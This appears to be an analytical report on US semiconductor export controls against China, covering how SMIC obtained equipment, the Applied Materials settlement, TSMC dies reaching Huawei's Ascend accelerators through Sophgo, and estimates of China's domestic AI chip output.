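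Industry sources expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, though part of it would go to 14 nm customers. Raimondo said in September 2023 that there was no evidence of production at scale, but so little was known about yield or capacity that this lack of evidence did not indicate that production was small.

### How SMIC got its machines

SMIC clearly used American technology. As Allen stresses, this does not establish a violation, because a machine bought before a rule took effect, or under a licence, was bought lawfully. Bloomberg's sources said that before the October 2022 rules SMIC had obtained the American machines used for the chip, according to iTnews Asia's *Huawei, SMIC used US tech to make advanced 7-nanometer chips*. Bloomberg had earlier reported that SMIC also used technology from the Dutch company ASML, as Quartz notes.

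The volume of lawful purchases makes this account credible. Between 2016 and 2020 SMIC bought 180 machines from one American supplier, Applied Materials, for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). SMIC was selling 14 nm chips by 2019, so it already had nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm.

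The "uniquely required" test in SMIC's December 2020 listing did little to stop further purchases. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) warned within weeks that SMIC could keep importing American technology for its older processes and might already own much of what it needed for the newer ones. A supplier could truthfully state in an application that its machine was also used for 14 nm production, and officials often approved the sale. The listing covered only goods subject to US rules, so many machines that American companies built in places such as Singapore and Malaysia needed no application.

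SMIC's most advanced plant continued to receive some American goods until late 2023. Entegris, a chip-industry supplier, said it had shipped to the plant under a valid licence until the Commerce Department suspended such licences, according to the South China Morning Post's *US targets China’s top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. The Japan Times (2024) identifies the plant as SMIC South and reports that the suspension stopped shipments of materials and parts worth millions of dollars. Licence refusals had been the norm for such sites since August 2021, so Entegris was either an exception or still using an older licence.

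Until mid-2023 SMIC could also buy largely without restriction from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Several of Allen's sources said Korean firms were replacing American parts and training Chinese staff. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have lawfully acquired enough advanced DUV machines to make more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined.

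These lawful routes are enough to explain the Kirin 9000s, but they do not rule out illegal ones. SemiAnalysis, citing rumours from China, was the main source of the accusation that SMIC had lied to its suppliers about where it would use their machines. One industry source told Allen that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant" even after October 2022. Allen noted that nobody had provided proof for or against such claims.

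The claim about parts is more plausible than the one about whole machines. SMIC had years to buy machines openly, but an advanced production line continually needs parts and maintenance. The October 2022 rules barred American suppliers from knowingly providing either without a licence.

### The design software and the delivery to Huawei

The argument that Huawei designed the chip with unlicensed American software is based on timing. Huawei announced a breakthrough in design tools for 14 nm chips only in March 2023, and outsiders had not verified the claim. Allen argues that Huawei could not have finished 7 nm tools in time to design a phone processor that went on sale five months later. The remaining explanation is that it used the American software it had licensed to design its first 7 nm chip in 2018.

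The inference is reasonable, but it rests on ruling out alternatives. ChinaTalk described the tools as "outdated (or pilfered)", and the distinction matters because continuing to run an old copy is different from obtaining a stolen new one. A teardown can't resolve this, since the die contains no record of which program produced its layout.

The clearest sign of a breach is that SMIC delivered the chips to Huawei. Under the 2020 rule, this delivery needed a US licence even if SMIC had bought its machines lawfully. Republican members of Congress alleged a violation soon after the launch, and Allen thought they seemed to be right.

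Huawei and SMIC have denied the wrongdoing that the US government alleged when it put them on the Entity List. China never agreed to the US rules, so even if the two governments agreed on every fact about the chip, they could still disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

### The Applied Materials settlement

In February 2026 BIS published the best-documented case of illegal equipment sales to SMIC. It involved ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

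Until September 2020 Applied Materials built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. On 25 September BIS told the company by letter that such shipments now needed a licence. The company applied for licences but also sped up a plan to move the last stages of assembly and testing to its subsidiary in South Korea. Its trade staff reasoned that the Korean work would "substantially transform" the equipment into a foreign product outside the US rules. Managers were under pressure to keep SMIC as a customer. Losing it would have cost the company more than $1 billion a year, and a manager wrote in January 2021 that competitors were offering to deliver immediately.

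BIS rejected the legal theory. The test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The machines were still American because production had begun in Massachusetts in response to SMIC's orders and nearly all the parts had been shipped from there. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. Of the 56 violations, two were attempts and 54 were completed shipments, worth $118.5 million, between March 2021 and June 2022. US authorities appear to have brought no criminal charges, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

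The Bureau of Industry and Security listed which SMIC unit received each machine, so it is possible to check for a link to N+2. AnandTech's 2019 overview, *SMIC*, describes SMIC South as the site for leading-edge processes and lists only 28 nm and older processes at the other factories. SMIC planned its newer Shenzhen factory for 28 nm and above, according to the South China Morning Post's *SMIC joins Shenzhen government in US$2.35 billion chip foundry*.

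| SMIC unit | Completed shipments | Approximate value | Processes at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Manufacturing South China | 8 | $19.5 million | 14 nm and 7 nm-class, if this is SMIC South |
| Semiconductor Manufacturing North China, Beijing | 29 | $63.3 million | 28 nm and older |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million | 28 nm and older |
| SMIC's other units in Tianjin, Beijing and Shanghai | 7 | $13.4 million | 28 nm and older |

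Only the eight machines sent to the South China unit are obvious candidates for having helped make the phone's processor. The unit's name matches SMIC South, and the machines left Korea early enough, between March 2021 and April 2022. But SMIC South also produced 14 nm chips, which require implanters just as N+2 chips do, and BIS did not connect any machine to a particular process. The machines may have been used for N+2, but this is unproven. The eight shipments were also worth little compared with the $1.4 billion of equipment SMIC had already bought from the same company.

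Most of the machines seem to have served older production. SMIC told Applied Materials that implanters were the bottleneck for expanding its North China unit in Beijing. SMIC could later have moved machines from Beijing to Shanghai, which would fit SemiAnalysis's theory that 28 nm equipment was diverted, but the order contains no evidence of such a move.

The conduct behind the settlement also differs from the deception by SMIC that people suspected in 2023. Applied Materials knew its customer was SMIC and used its own production plan to get round the licence requirement.

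The smaller penalties of 2026 also involved sellers who misunderstood the rules. Coastal PVA, a Californian maker of brushes used in chipmaking, told BIS that it had not known its sales to SMIC were prohibited, and the Chinese subsidiary of the German firm Exyte had not realised that US rules covered transfers inside China, according to Kharon (2026). These cases show that illegal supply existed, but they are a biased sample of it, because American investigators can obtain an American company's emails far more easily than a Chinese shell company's.

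### What people thought the phone proved

In late 2023, Chinese state media argued that the Mate 60 Pro showed the export controls had failed. Triolo saw the phone as the unsurprising result of skilful adjustment by Chinese firms, but did not claim that the controls were useless.

SemiAnalysis and several Republican members of Congress argued that SMIC and Huawei had evaded the controls, and that Washington should close the gaps.

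Hogan, Schleich and Reinsch thought the controls were slowing China down. They expected SMIC's 7 nm output to be small and expensive, and the company to make little further progress without EUV.

Each reading implied something about what SMIC would do next:

| Reading | What it led people to expect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The controls had failed | Continued progress despite sanctions | SMIC brought out N+3 by late 2025, but it was still 7 nm-class |
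| SMIC had evaded the controls | Advanced production would stall if the US and its allies cut off equipment and servicing | The US cut off SMIC South in late 2023, and SMIC still brought out N+3 |
| The controls had slowed China | Small, costly output and a "hard stop" below 7 nm | Huawei kept launching phones with SMIC processors, and N+3 was denser than N+2 but short of 5 nm |

Schleich and Reinsch's prediction of a "hard stop" was too strong, since SMIC later increased its transistor density with N+3, apparently without EUV. But they were right that 5 nm would be much harder. In February 2024 *China's 5nm chip capability deepens Western concern* (2024) treated Chinese 5 nm chips as an emerging capability, with yield and cost as the obstacles. Almost two years later, N+3 still fell well short of 5 nm. The processor in Huawei's flagship phone of late 2025 was therefore made with a less advanced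 process than TSMC had used for a Huawei processor in 2020.

That is good evidence that Huawei lost ground, and there is reason to attribute the loss to the controls. Industry sources told Allen that ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC had planned to develop an EUV process with European research laboratories, before the Dutch government blocked the sales under American pressure. SMIC would probably have reached 5 nm sooner with those machines.

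The controls also helped SMIC by giving it a demanding customer. Huawei had previously taken its best designs to TSMC, and once it no longer could, it had a strong reason to pay SMIC for difficult production. Allen concluded that the United States had given China a powerful incentive to become self-sufficient without making the restrictions tight enough to prevent it.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose argument both Allen and ChinaTalk cite, thought instead that success at 7 nm with foreign machines could distract China from the slower work of building its own lithography industry, and so delay its progress past 5 nm. N+3 isn't evidence for or against this claim, because a better chip made on imported machines is compatible with either faster or slower progress on Chinese ones.

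The evidence for evasion is mixed. ChinaTalk predicted that equipment already in China would become useless if the United States raised its thresholds or banned servicing. SMIC's advanced lines kept running after the American cut-off of late 2023, which could mean that it was getting illicit parts. But SMIC could also have relied on stockpiled parts, suppliers in other countries or Chinese substitutes, and its later chips are consistent with any of these explanations.

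YMTC is a useful comparison because the United States restricted it much more severely than SMIC. After the near-total American ban of December 2022, YMTC had to abandon plans for a more advanced flash memory product. Within a year, however, newspapers reported that it was confident enough to restart advanced production with American equipment it had already bought, Dutch and Japanese machines, and improving Chinese ones. The ban disrupted YMTC more than the looser rules disrupted SMIC, but those reports suggest it only delayed YMTC's advanced production.

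Much of the disagreement was about the aim of the controls. Allen understood the October 2022 policy as an attempt to push Chinese production back to a level less advanced than 14 nm, and by that standard it had clearly failed. Hogan considered even a freeze at 14 nm unrealistic, because SMIC had reached 7 nm before the policy began, and asked instead whether the controls were impeding further progress. The Biden administration had also described its goal as keeping the largest possible lead. N+3 trails the leading processes, which suggests the administration partly achieved that goal.

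The forecast most relevant to AI is the hardest to assess. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2023 that, without tighter controls, Huawei and other Chinese firms would within two years deliver large numbers of SMIC-made AI chips comparable to Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Huawei did later sell accelerators in large numbers, but TSMC had made many of the dies inside them.

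## How did chips made by TSMC end up in Huawei's AI accelerators?

The chips almost certainly came through an intermediary. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to people who spoke to Reuters. TSMC probably made between two and three million of these dies before it stopped in October 2024, and most or all of them seem to have gone to Huawei. Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei. The teardown identified TSMC as the manufacturer, but tracing the die to a customer took order records, which are not public.

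### From the teardown to the order

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2 card containing an Ascend 910B, which most observers then believed SMIC had made. The chip package contained a main die for the AI calculations, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a silicon interposer. TechInsights concluded that the main die was made with N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's 7 nm process for chips with high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

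TSMC probably did not package the chips. The packaging strongly resembled the method TSMC uses for AI chips, but TechInsights suspected it was a Chinese copy. If so, TSMC shipped bare dies or whole wafers and never handled the finished accelerator with its memory attached.

TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its findings, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Japan Times. This was a couple of weeks before Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) broke the news on 22 October. The timing fits 11 October, the date the unnamed Taiwanese official gave for TSMC's discovery. TSMC seems to have learned of the problem from an outside laboratory after its own customer checks missed it.

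Within days, Reuters and The Information named Sophgo as the customer, citing industry and government sources. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, Sophgo's order reportedly matched the die in the 910B, and TSMC suspended shipments to the company.

Some of the first accounts made the affair sound much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported that TSMC had indicated that Huawei tried to order the 910B through a proxy, and that TSMC had uncovered the plan and refused. A refused order does not explain how a TSMC die ended up on a card that TechInsights had already bought.

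TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei all denied wrongdoing. TSMC said it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020", which could be true of its direct sales even if Sophgo passed every die on to Huawei. Huawei also said it had done no business with TSMC since then.

Sophgo said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove that it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation". One reason to take the denial seriously is Sophgo's ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines whose boss reportedly co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes and, as heise online pointed out, could hardly risk losing access to them.

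The matching design is stronger evidence against Sophgo. Two companies might independently order AI chips of similar size and performance, but they would not arrive at the same layout by chance. The match does not show who at Sophgo knew where the dies were going, or how they got from Sophgo to Huawei, and the public knows of it only through anonymous sources. The US government was evidently convinced, since it put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that an unnamed Taiwanese official also told the New York Times that the chips had "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

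### Old stock or a new order?

When the teardown became public, Huawei could plausibly have stockpiled the TSMC dies before the ban rather than obtained them through a third party. It had reportedly bought chips worth billions of euros in 2020, before the ban took effect, and its 2023 laptop contained a TSMC processor from 2020. TSMC had also lawfully made the Ascend 910, the 910B's predecessor, until export controls stopped it.

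The die alone ruled out the simplest version of this theory, in which Huawei had relabelled leftover Ascend 910s. TSMC made the 910 on its N7+ process, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, and the 910B's die on N7HPC. The 910B also has fewer cores than the 910, as shown by die photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which still described the 910B as a SMIC product. The two are easy to confuse because Huawei sold the 910 on a card called the Atlas 300T and the 910B on the Atlas 300T A2.

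But Huawei could also have ordered the new design before September 2020 and stored the dies. Examining the dies could not rule this out, because TSMC's 7 nm process was already in mass production by 2018. A late date code on the package would not have ruled it out either.

Huawei could not meet demand for its AI chips after the 2020 rule cut off its supply from TSMC, according to CSIS. This is one argument against a large hidden stock, since two million spare dies should have prevented the shortage unless Huawei lacked something else, such as memory.

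The order records are better evidence against the old-stock explanation. If the dies had been old stock, TSMC's records should have linked them to an order from Huawei. They reportedly linked them to Sophgo, which TSMC was still supplying in October 2024, when it suspended shipments. A year later TSMC said of the same chip: "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then." That implies it had been making the chip until October 2024.

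In its first report on the teardown, heise online reasonably objected that TSMC knew the Ascend 910 and would have recognised it in another company's order, so the diversion theory required the 910B to be an extensively new design. The 910B did have a different design, and it was made on a different process. These differences ruled out relabelled 910s, and they also help to explain how the order got past TSMC.

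The remaining possibility, that SMIC had made an unusually exact copy, was unlikely. TechInsights had already measured SMIC's N+2 process, so it was well placed to tell it from TSMC's. The Sophgo order could also explain the chips without such a copy.

TSMC's remark about halting manufacture is the best available source on when it made the dies in Huawei's later accelerators, and it is incompatible with production ending in 2020. Some online summaries still claim that TSMC made the dies before it stopped supplying Huawei that year. October 2024 also circulates as the month of manufacture. Both dates probably come from misreading TSMC's later statement, which gives September 2020 as the end of its dealings with Huawei and October 2024 as the month TechInsights analysed the die.

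### When the orders began and ended

The supply of TSMC chips to Huawei through Sophgo fairly clearly ended in October 2024, since both the suspension of shipments and TSMC's later statement point to that month. When it began is less certain. The best public source is *Moolenaar*, an August 2026 statement by the House Select Committee on China about a letter from its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. It dates Huawei's purchases to 2023 and 2024. The committee was arguing for stricter rules and gave no order dates, but it had no obvious reason to get the years wrong. Epoch AI mentions only 2024, in a footnote that also covers Huawei's memory purchases.

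If the committee is right, TSMC supplied the dies for at least nine months and at most about 21, depending on when in 2023 the supply began. Reports that Huawei was selling 910B systems as early as 2022 do not quite fit this timeline. SMIC may have made the dies in those early systems, since it already had a 7 nm-class process, or the orders at TSMC may have begun earlier than the committee says. A teardown of a 910B known to have been sold in 2022 could help show which explanation is right.

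Besides restricting sales to Huawei, US rules required TSMC to have a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* that the design was plainly for AI. He argued that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that a restricted company like Huawei would get it. On that view, making the dies for Sophgo was a problem even if none had reached Huawei.

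Sophgo was also an odd buyer for such a large die. It specialised in AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis, and this die measured about 666 square millimetres, not far below the practical maximum. The order was a reason to ask who would use the chips, though it did not prove diversion, since a small company can decide to enter a new market.

### How many dies?

TSMC must know how many dies it made, but the public figures come from anonymous officials and outside analysts:

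| Source | Date | Estimate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officials, in CSIS | March 2025 | More than 2 million | Ascend 910B dies that TSMC made, all by then with Huawei |
| Heim, in Reuters | April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | Dies matching Sophgo's design that "likely" reached Huawei |
| SemiAnalysis | April 2025 | 2.9 million | Dies that TSMC provided, from about $500 million of wafers |

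The SemiAnalysis estimate comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The figures are consistent, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum, but they may not be independent. CSIS thanked Heim for feedback on its paper, and Heim and SemiAnalysis published nearly the same number within about a week of each other. Moolenaar also used the figure of nearly three million in a letter that the House Select Committee on China published in December 2025. A 2026 letter to BIS, available from the Senate Banking Committee, refers more cautiously to "potentially millions" of chips.

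SemiAnalysis's figures of $500 million and 2.9 million dies work out to about $172 a die. This should equal the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it.

CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer 300 mm across. A standard approximation gives the same answer:

π × 150² / 665.61 − π × 300 / √(2 × 665.61) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80.

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

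Neither the price nor the yield of Sophgo's order is public. The following table therefore shows what the price would have to be at different yields for SemiAnalysis's numbers to agree:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Implied price per wafer | Wafers needed for 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 33 | $5,700 | 87,000 |
| 60% | 48 | $8,300 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 64 | $11,000 | 45,000 |
| 100% | 80 | $13,800 | 36,000 |

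The lowest yield is CSIS's figure for Nvidia's graphics processors when Nvidia moved them to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Sophgo's yield was probably higher, because TSMC had about three more years of experience with the process by the time it made Sophgo's chips.

If Sophgo paid $10,000 a wafer, a figure chosen only for illustration, SemiAnalysis's numbers of 2.9 million dies for $500 million would require 58 working dies per wafer, a yield of about 72 per cent. If TSMC delivered only 2 million dies for the same $500 million, each would have cost $250, and the yield would have been 50 per cent. Both yields are believable, so the price is consistent with either number of dies.

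The $500 million may not be an independent figure either. In April 2025 the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and Reuters's sources said the penalty could reach $1 billion or more. They said the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of $1 billion implies sales of at least $500 million. About a week later SemiAnalysis published its figure of roughly $500 million and wrote, wrongly, that TSMC was already being fined $1 billion. SemiAnalysis may have had its own source for the wafer purchases, or it may have halved the reported penalty, in which case $500 million is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

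SemiAnalysis had also given a very different account six months earlier, in October 2024. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and many other Chinese design firms. They considered this a low volume compared with the tens of thousands of wafers SMIC had run for the 910B. Even with a perfect yield, the firm's later estimate of 2.9 million dies would require about 36,000 wafers, and ten thousand wafers could have supplied at most 800,000 dies. The later estimate is probably better, since it agrees with Heim's and is at least compatible with what officials told CSIS, but the size of the revision shows how little outsiders knew in the weeks after the discovery.

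The number of dies is also larger than the number of accelerators they can produce. Patel and colleagues wrote that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Since a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, that accounts for every die:

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000.

It doesn't allow for dies ruined during packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, the dies set aside for 1.05 million 910Cs would have produced about 790,000 working ones, and the officials' 2 million dies would have produced 750,000 rather than a million.

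### The same die in the Ascend 910C

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained an Ascend 910C, Huawei's newer accelerator, and finished its first analyses, which it released to early-access subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the results widely known in October. TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies. It also found HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

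TSMC replied that the 910C appeared to contain the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", Bloomberg reported. This is plausible because Huawei had a large stock of those dies. Finding a TSMC die in a product that entered mass shipment in 2025 therefore did not mean that TSMC was still supplying Huawei.

The physical evidence supports only part of TSMC's reply. TechInsights could compare the new samples with the die from the Atlas card to see whether the design and process were the same. But dies with the same design look alike whether TSMC made them in early 2024 or in 2025, so the claim that none was more recent depends on TSMC's production records.

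SK Hynix repeated that it had stopped dealing with Huawei, and Samsung said it had no business with the listed companies. It was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained their memory.

The teardowns also did not establish what share of Huawei's accelerators contained TSMC dies. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They did not give the number of samples, which determines how strong this evidence is. Two random samples would show with 95 per cent confidence only that more than 22 per cent of the accelerators contained TSMC dies, while ten would raise that figure to 74 per cent.

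However, the samples were probably not random, and some Ascends reportedly contained dies made in China. A source gave CSIS a yield for SMIC's production of the 910B, and SemiAnalysis itself counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's output. The teardowns are therefore good evidence that TSMC dies were common in the 910B and 910C, but weak evidence of their exact share.

### Claims about Huawei's other chips

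SemiAnalysis believes that the diversion went further. In April 2025 it passed on a rumour, which it could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company. Five months later, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believe Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that connect the accelerators in its large AI systems, and that Huawei is stockpiling this equipment. They also believe that TSMC made the Kunpeng 930, a Huawei server processor, on its 5 nm process.

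If the allegation about the Kunpeng is true, it is in one respect more serious than the Sophgo affair, because Huawei would have obtained chips from a process that no Chinese foundry could match. Getting chips from TSMC would also have left Huawei more of SMIC's limited capacity for Ascend dies.

Patel and colleagues support the allegations with a picture of the Kunpeng 930, the precedent of the Sophgo order and Huawei's strong motive. They also write that there is "ample evidence" that Chinese companies are still using shell companies to reach TSMC. The precedent and the motive make the allegations believable, but both would be just as strong if TSMC had made neither chip.

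A teardown could test part of the claim about the Kunpeng. If the chip's dimensions matched a 5 nm process, that would suggest SMIC didn't make it, because SMIC's best process in late 2025 was still 7 nm-class. But it would not prove diversion, because TSMC made 5 nm chips for Huawei lawfully until September 2020, and Huawei was still selling some of that stock years later. An analyst would also need evidence that the Kunpeng's design was more recent, such as a connection standard that did not exist in 2020. Measurements would be less useful for the switches unless they showed a process that only TSMC had.

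TSMC's reply about the 910C covered only the hardware that TechInsights had examined, so it does not address these allegations. After October 2024, TSMC knew the layout of the 910B die and could search its orders for it, so another intermediary would have had difficulty ordering the die again. That search would not find a server processor or a network switch, which would have a different layout.

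## How many AI chips could China make without foreign parts?

Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese factories could probably supply the processor dies and memory for about a million Huawei accelerators in 2026. Only about a quarter of these would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the rest would use slower memory. Huawei's output is a fair guide to China's, because Epoch AI assumes that the company accounts for 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. "Without foreign parts" refers here to the accelerator's contents, since the factories still depend on foreign machines.

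Supply accounting and teardowns are the two main ways to tell domestic production from evasion. In supply accounting, analysts estimate how many chips a country's factories could have made and compare that with the number in use. If more are in use, the extra chips came from old stock or diversion, or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### From wafers to accelerators

The calculation for the processor dies is

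accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging survival ÷ dies per accelerator.

Memory sets a separate limit, which is the number of memory stacks multiplied by the share that survives packaging, then divided by the number of stacks in each accelerator. Output cannot exceed the lower of the two limits.

About 80 Ascend 910B dies fit on a wafer, and a source told CSIS that roughly 20 per cent of those SMIC made were fully functional. That leaves about 16 working dies per wafer, enough for eight 910Cs, of which about six would survive packaging.

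For SMIC to match the roughly 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC, it would have needed

2,900,000 / 16 ≈ 181,000 wafers.

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, 181,000 wafers would take four months. But CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month early that year. At that rate, the same order would take nine months, with no wafers left for phone chips.

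The yield is also disputed. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 per cent, which would halve the number of wafers needed. CSIS's industry sources said the yield was still 20 per cent. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked but fell short of full performance.

If so, both figures could describe the same wafers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei sorts its newer processor dies and memory into many grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. The 910B also came in at least four versions. A yield figure therefore means little unless its source states which grades count as working.

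### Why the phone chip said little about AI chips

The simplest formula for how yield falls with die size assumes that defects fall at random and that any one of them ruins a die:

yield = exp(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 20 per cent on a die of 6.66 square centimetres implies

D = −ln(0.20) / 6.66 ≈ 0.24 defects per square centimetre.

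The same defect rate gives very different results for other dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro processor | 107 | 596 | 77% | 460 |
| Ascend 950 processor die | about 400 | 143 | 38% | 54 |
| Ascend 910B processor die | 666 | 80 | 20% | 16 |

A wafer that could supply 460 phones would therefore supply eight Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses. Larger chips also had lower yields at TSMC. According to CSIS, the yield there was 41.5 per cent for Nvidia's large processors and above 90 per cent for Apple's much smaller phone processor at roughly the same time.

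The formula also shows that a phone chip's yield is a poor predictor of an AI chip's. In 2023 industry sources put the yield of the Mate 60 Pro's processor at 50 per cent, which would imply a yield of only about 1 per cent on a die the size of the 910B's, or one working die per wafer. A phone chip yield of 77 per cent would imply 16 working dies of that size per wafer. Both phone yields were believable in 2023, so the phone did not show whether China could make a substantial number of AI chips domestically or almost none.

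The formula is too simple to settle the matter. CSIS later put the yield of SMIC's phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent. If those dies measure 107 mm², the formula implies a yield of 1 to 11 per cent for the 910B, which is below the reported 20 per cent. One possible reason is that defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than the formula predicts. Another is that CSIS counts a die as fully functional if its defects do not affect performance. The phone figure may also refer partly to a newer, larger processor.

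According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity because small mobile processors also made better business sense.

The smaller dies of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator of 2026, are consistent with a move from TSMC to SMIC. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them mainly to improve the yield. At the defect rate in the table, a wafer would provide dies for 27 Ascend 950s, compared with eight 910Cs. Each 950 has a lower rated performance than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide about twice as much computing power.

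Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950's dies on N+3, a newer process whose defect rate may well be higher. By the same arithmetic, the 950 would lose its advantage only if its yield fell below about 18 per cent.

TechInsights concluded in March 2026 that the N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because it expected low yields. Huawei has since put the 950 into commercial service. If its dies are made on N+3, that counts against the prediction, but it does not show that yields are good. TechInsights had allowed that China might continue without commercial success, and smaller dies are a sensible response to low yields.

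### What SMIC could have made

SMIC's capacity is uncertain partly because it depended on more than the number of lithography machines. In December 2024 industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography machines to make 85,000 wafers a month across its two most advanced Shanghai plants, which make 14 nm and more advanced chips. But it was short of American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting the chips' layers, and the shortage of inspection machines also held back its yield.

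SMIC then found some of this equipment inside China. CSIS's sources said two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had legally bought American machines and stockpiled them. SiEn and Pensun had told the sellers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any link to Huawei. SMIC negotiated for the machines in late 2024 and had them by early 2025. It then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. According to CSIS, moving the machines would have required a US licence. If the sources are right, some of SMIC's growth in domestic output depended on breaking US rules.

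Patel and colleagues' estimate of 45,000 wafers a month is close to SMIC's reported target. They called it conservative and expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also believe Huawei is building its own factories, whose combined output could exceed SMIC's, so counting only SMIC's output might miss a growing source of dies.

Supply accounting probably would not have revealed the TSMC dies in 2024 without a teardown. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, most of them 910Bs. If all were 910Bs, SMIC could have made the dies with about 32,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month. That was only 13 per cent of its reported 7 nm production, so an analyst could easily have concluded that every die was made in China.

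The number of AI chips China could make without foreign parts in 2025 depends on SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's shipments that year were 805,000 Ascend chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs and a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies, or 118,000 wafers from SMIC, roughly 10,000 a month.

If phone chips and other customers took 15,000 wafers a month, a capacity of 20,000 would have left SMIC with 5,000 for Ascends. Huawei needed about twice that, so the shortfall would have been evidence that it was using imported dies. With a capacity of 45,000, SMIC would have had 30,000 left, which was more than enough. For most of the year, outsiders could not tell which capacity was right, because SMIC was expanding from one towards the other.

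The number of chips in use is uncertain too. CSIS cites a report in the Chinese magazine Caijing that Ascends were the chips most likely to be underused in China, because little AI software ran on them. Counting only chips in use would therefore understate production, as would leaving out dies and finished accelerators in storage.

### 200,000 or 805,000 accelerators?

In 2025 a US official estimated that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September Patel and colleagues called this figure "significantly off the mark" and gave their own estimate of 805,000.

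Their estimate covers finished accelerators with dies from either TSMC or SMIC. The official's number, as publicly reported, may or may not include accelerators with imported dies.

If the official meant only domestic dies, both figures could be right. The 805,000 accelerators would contain about 1.46 million dies, and 200,000 910Cs would contain 400,000. The remaining 1.06 million could have come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which was large enough even after packaging losses and the accelerators shipped in 2024. SMIC would have needed about 2,800 wafers a month to make the other 400,000, which is plausible if it gave priority to phones.

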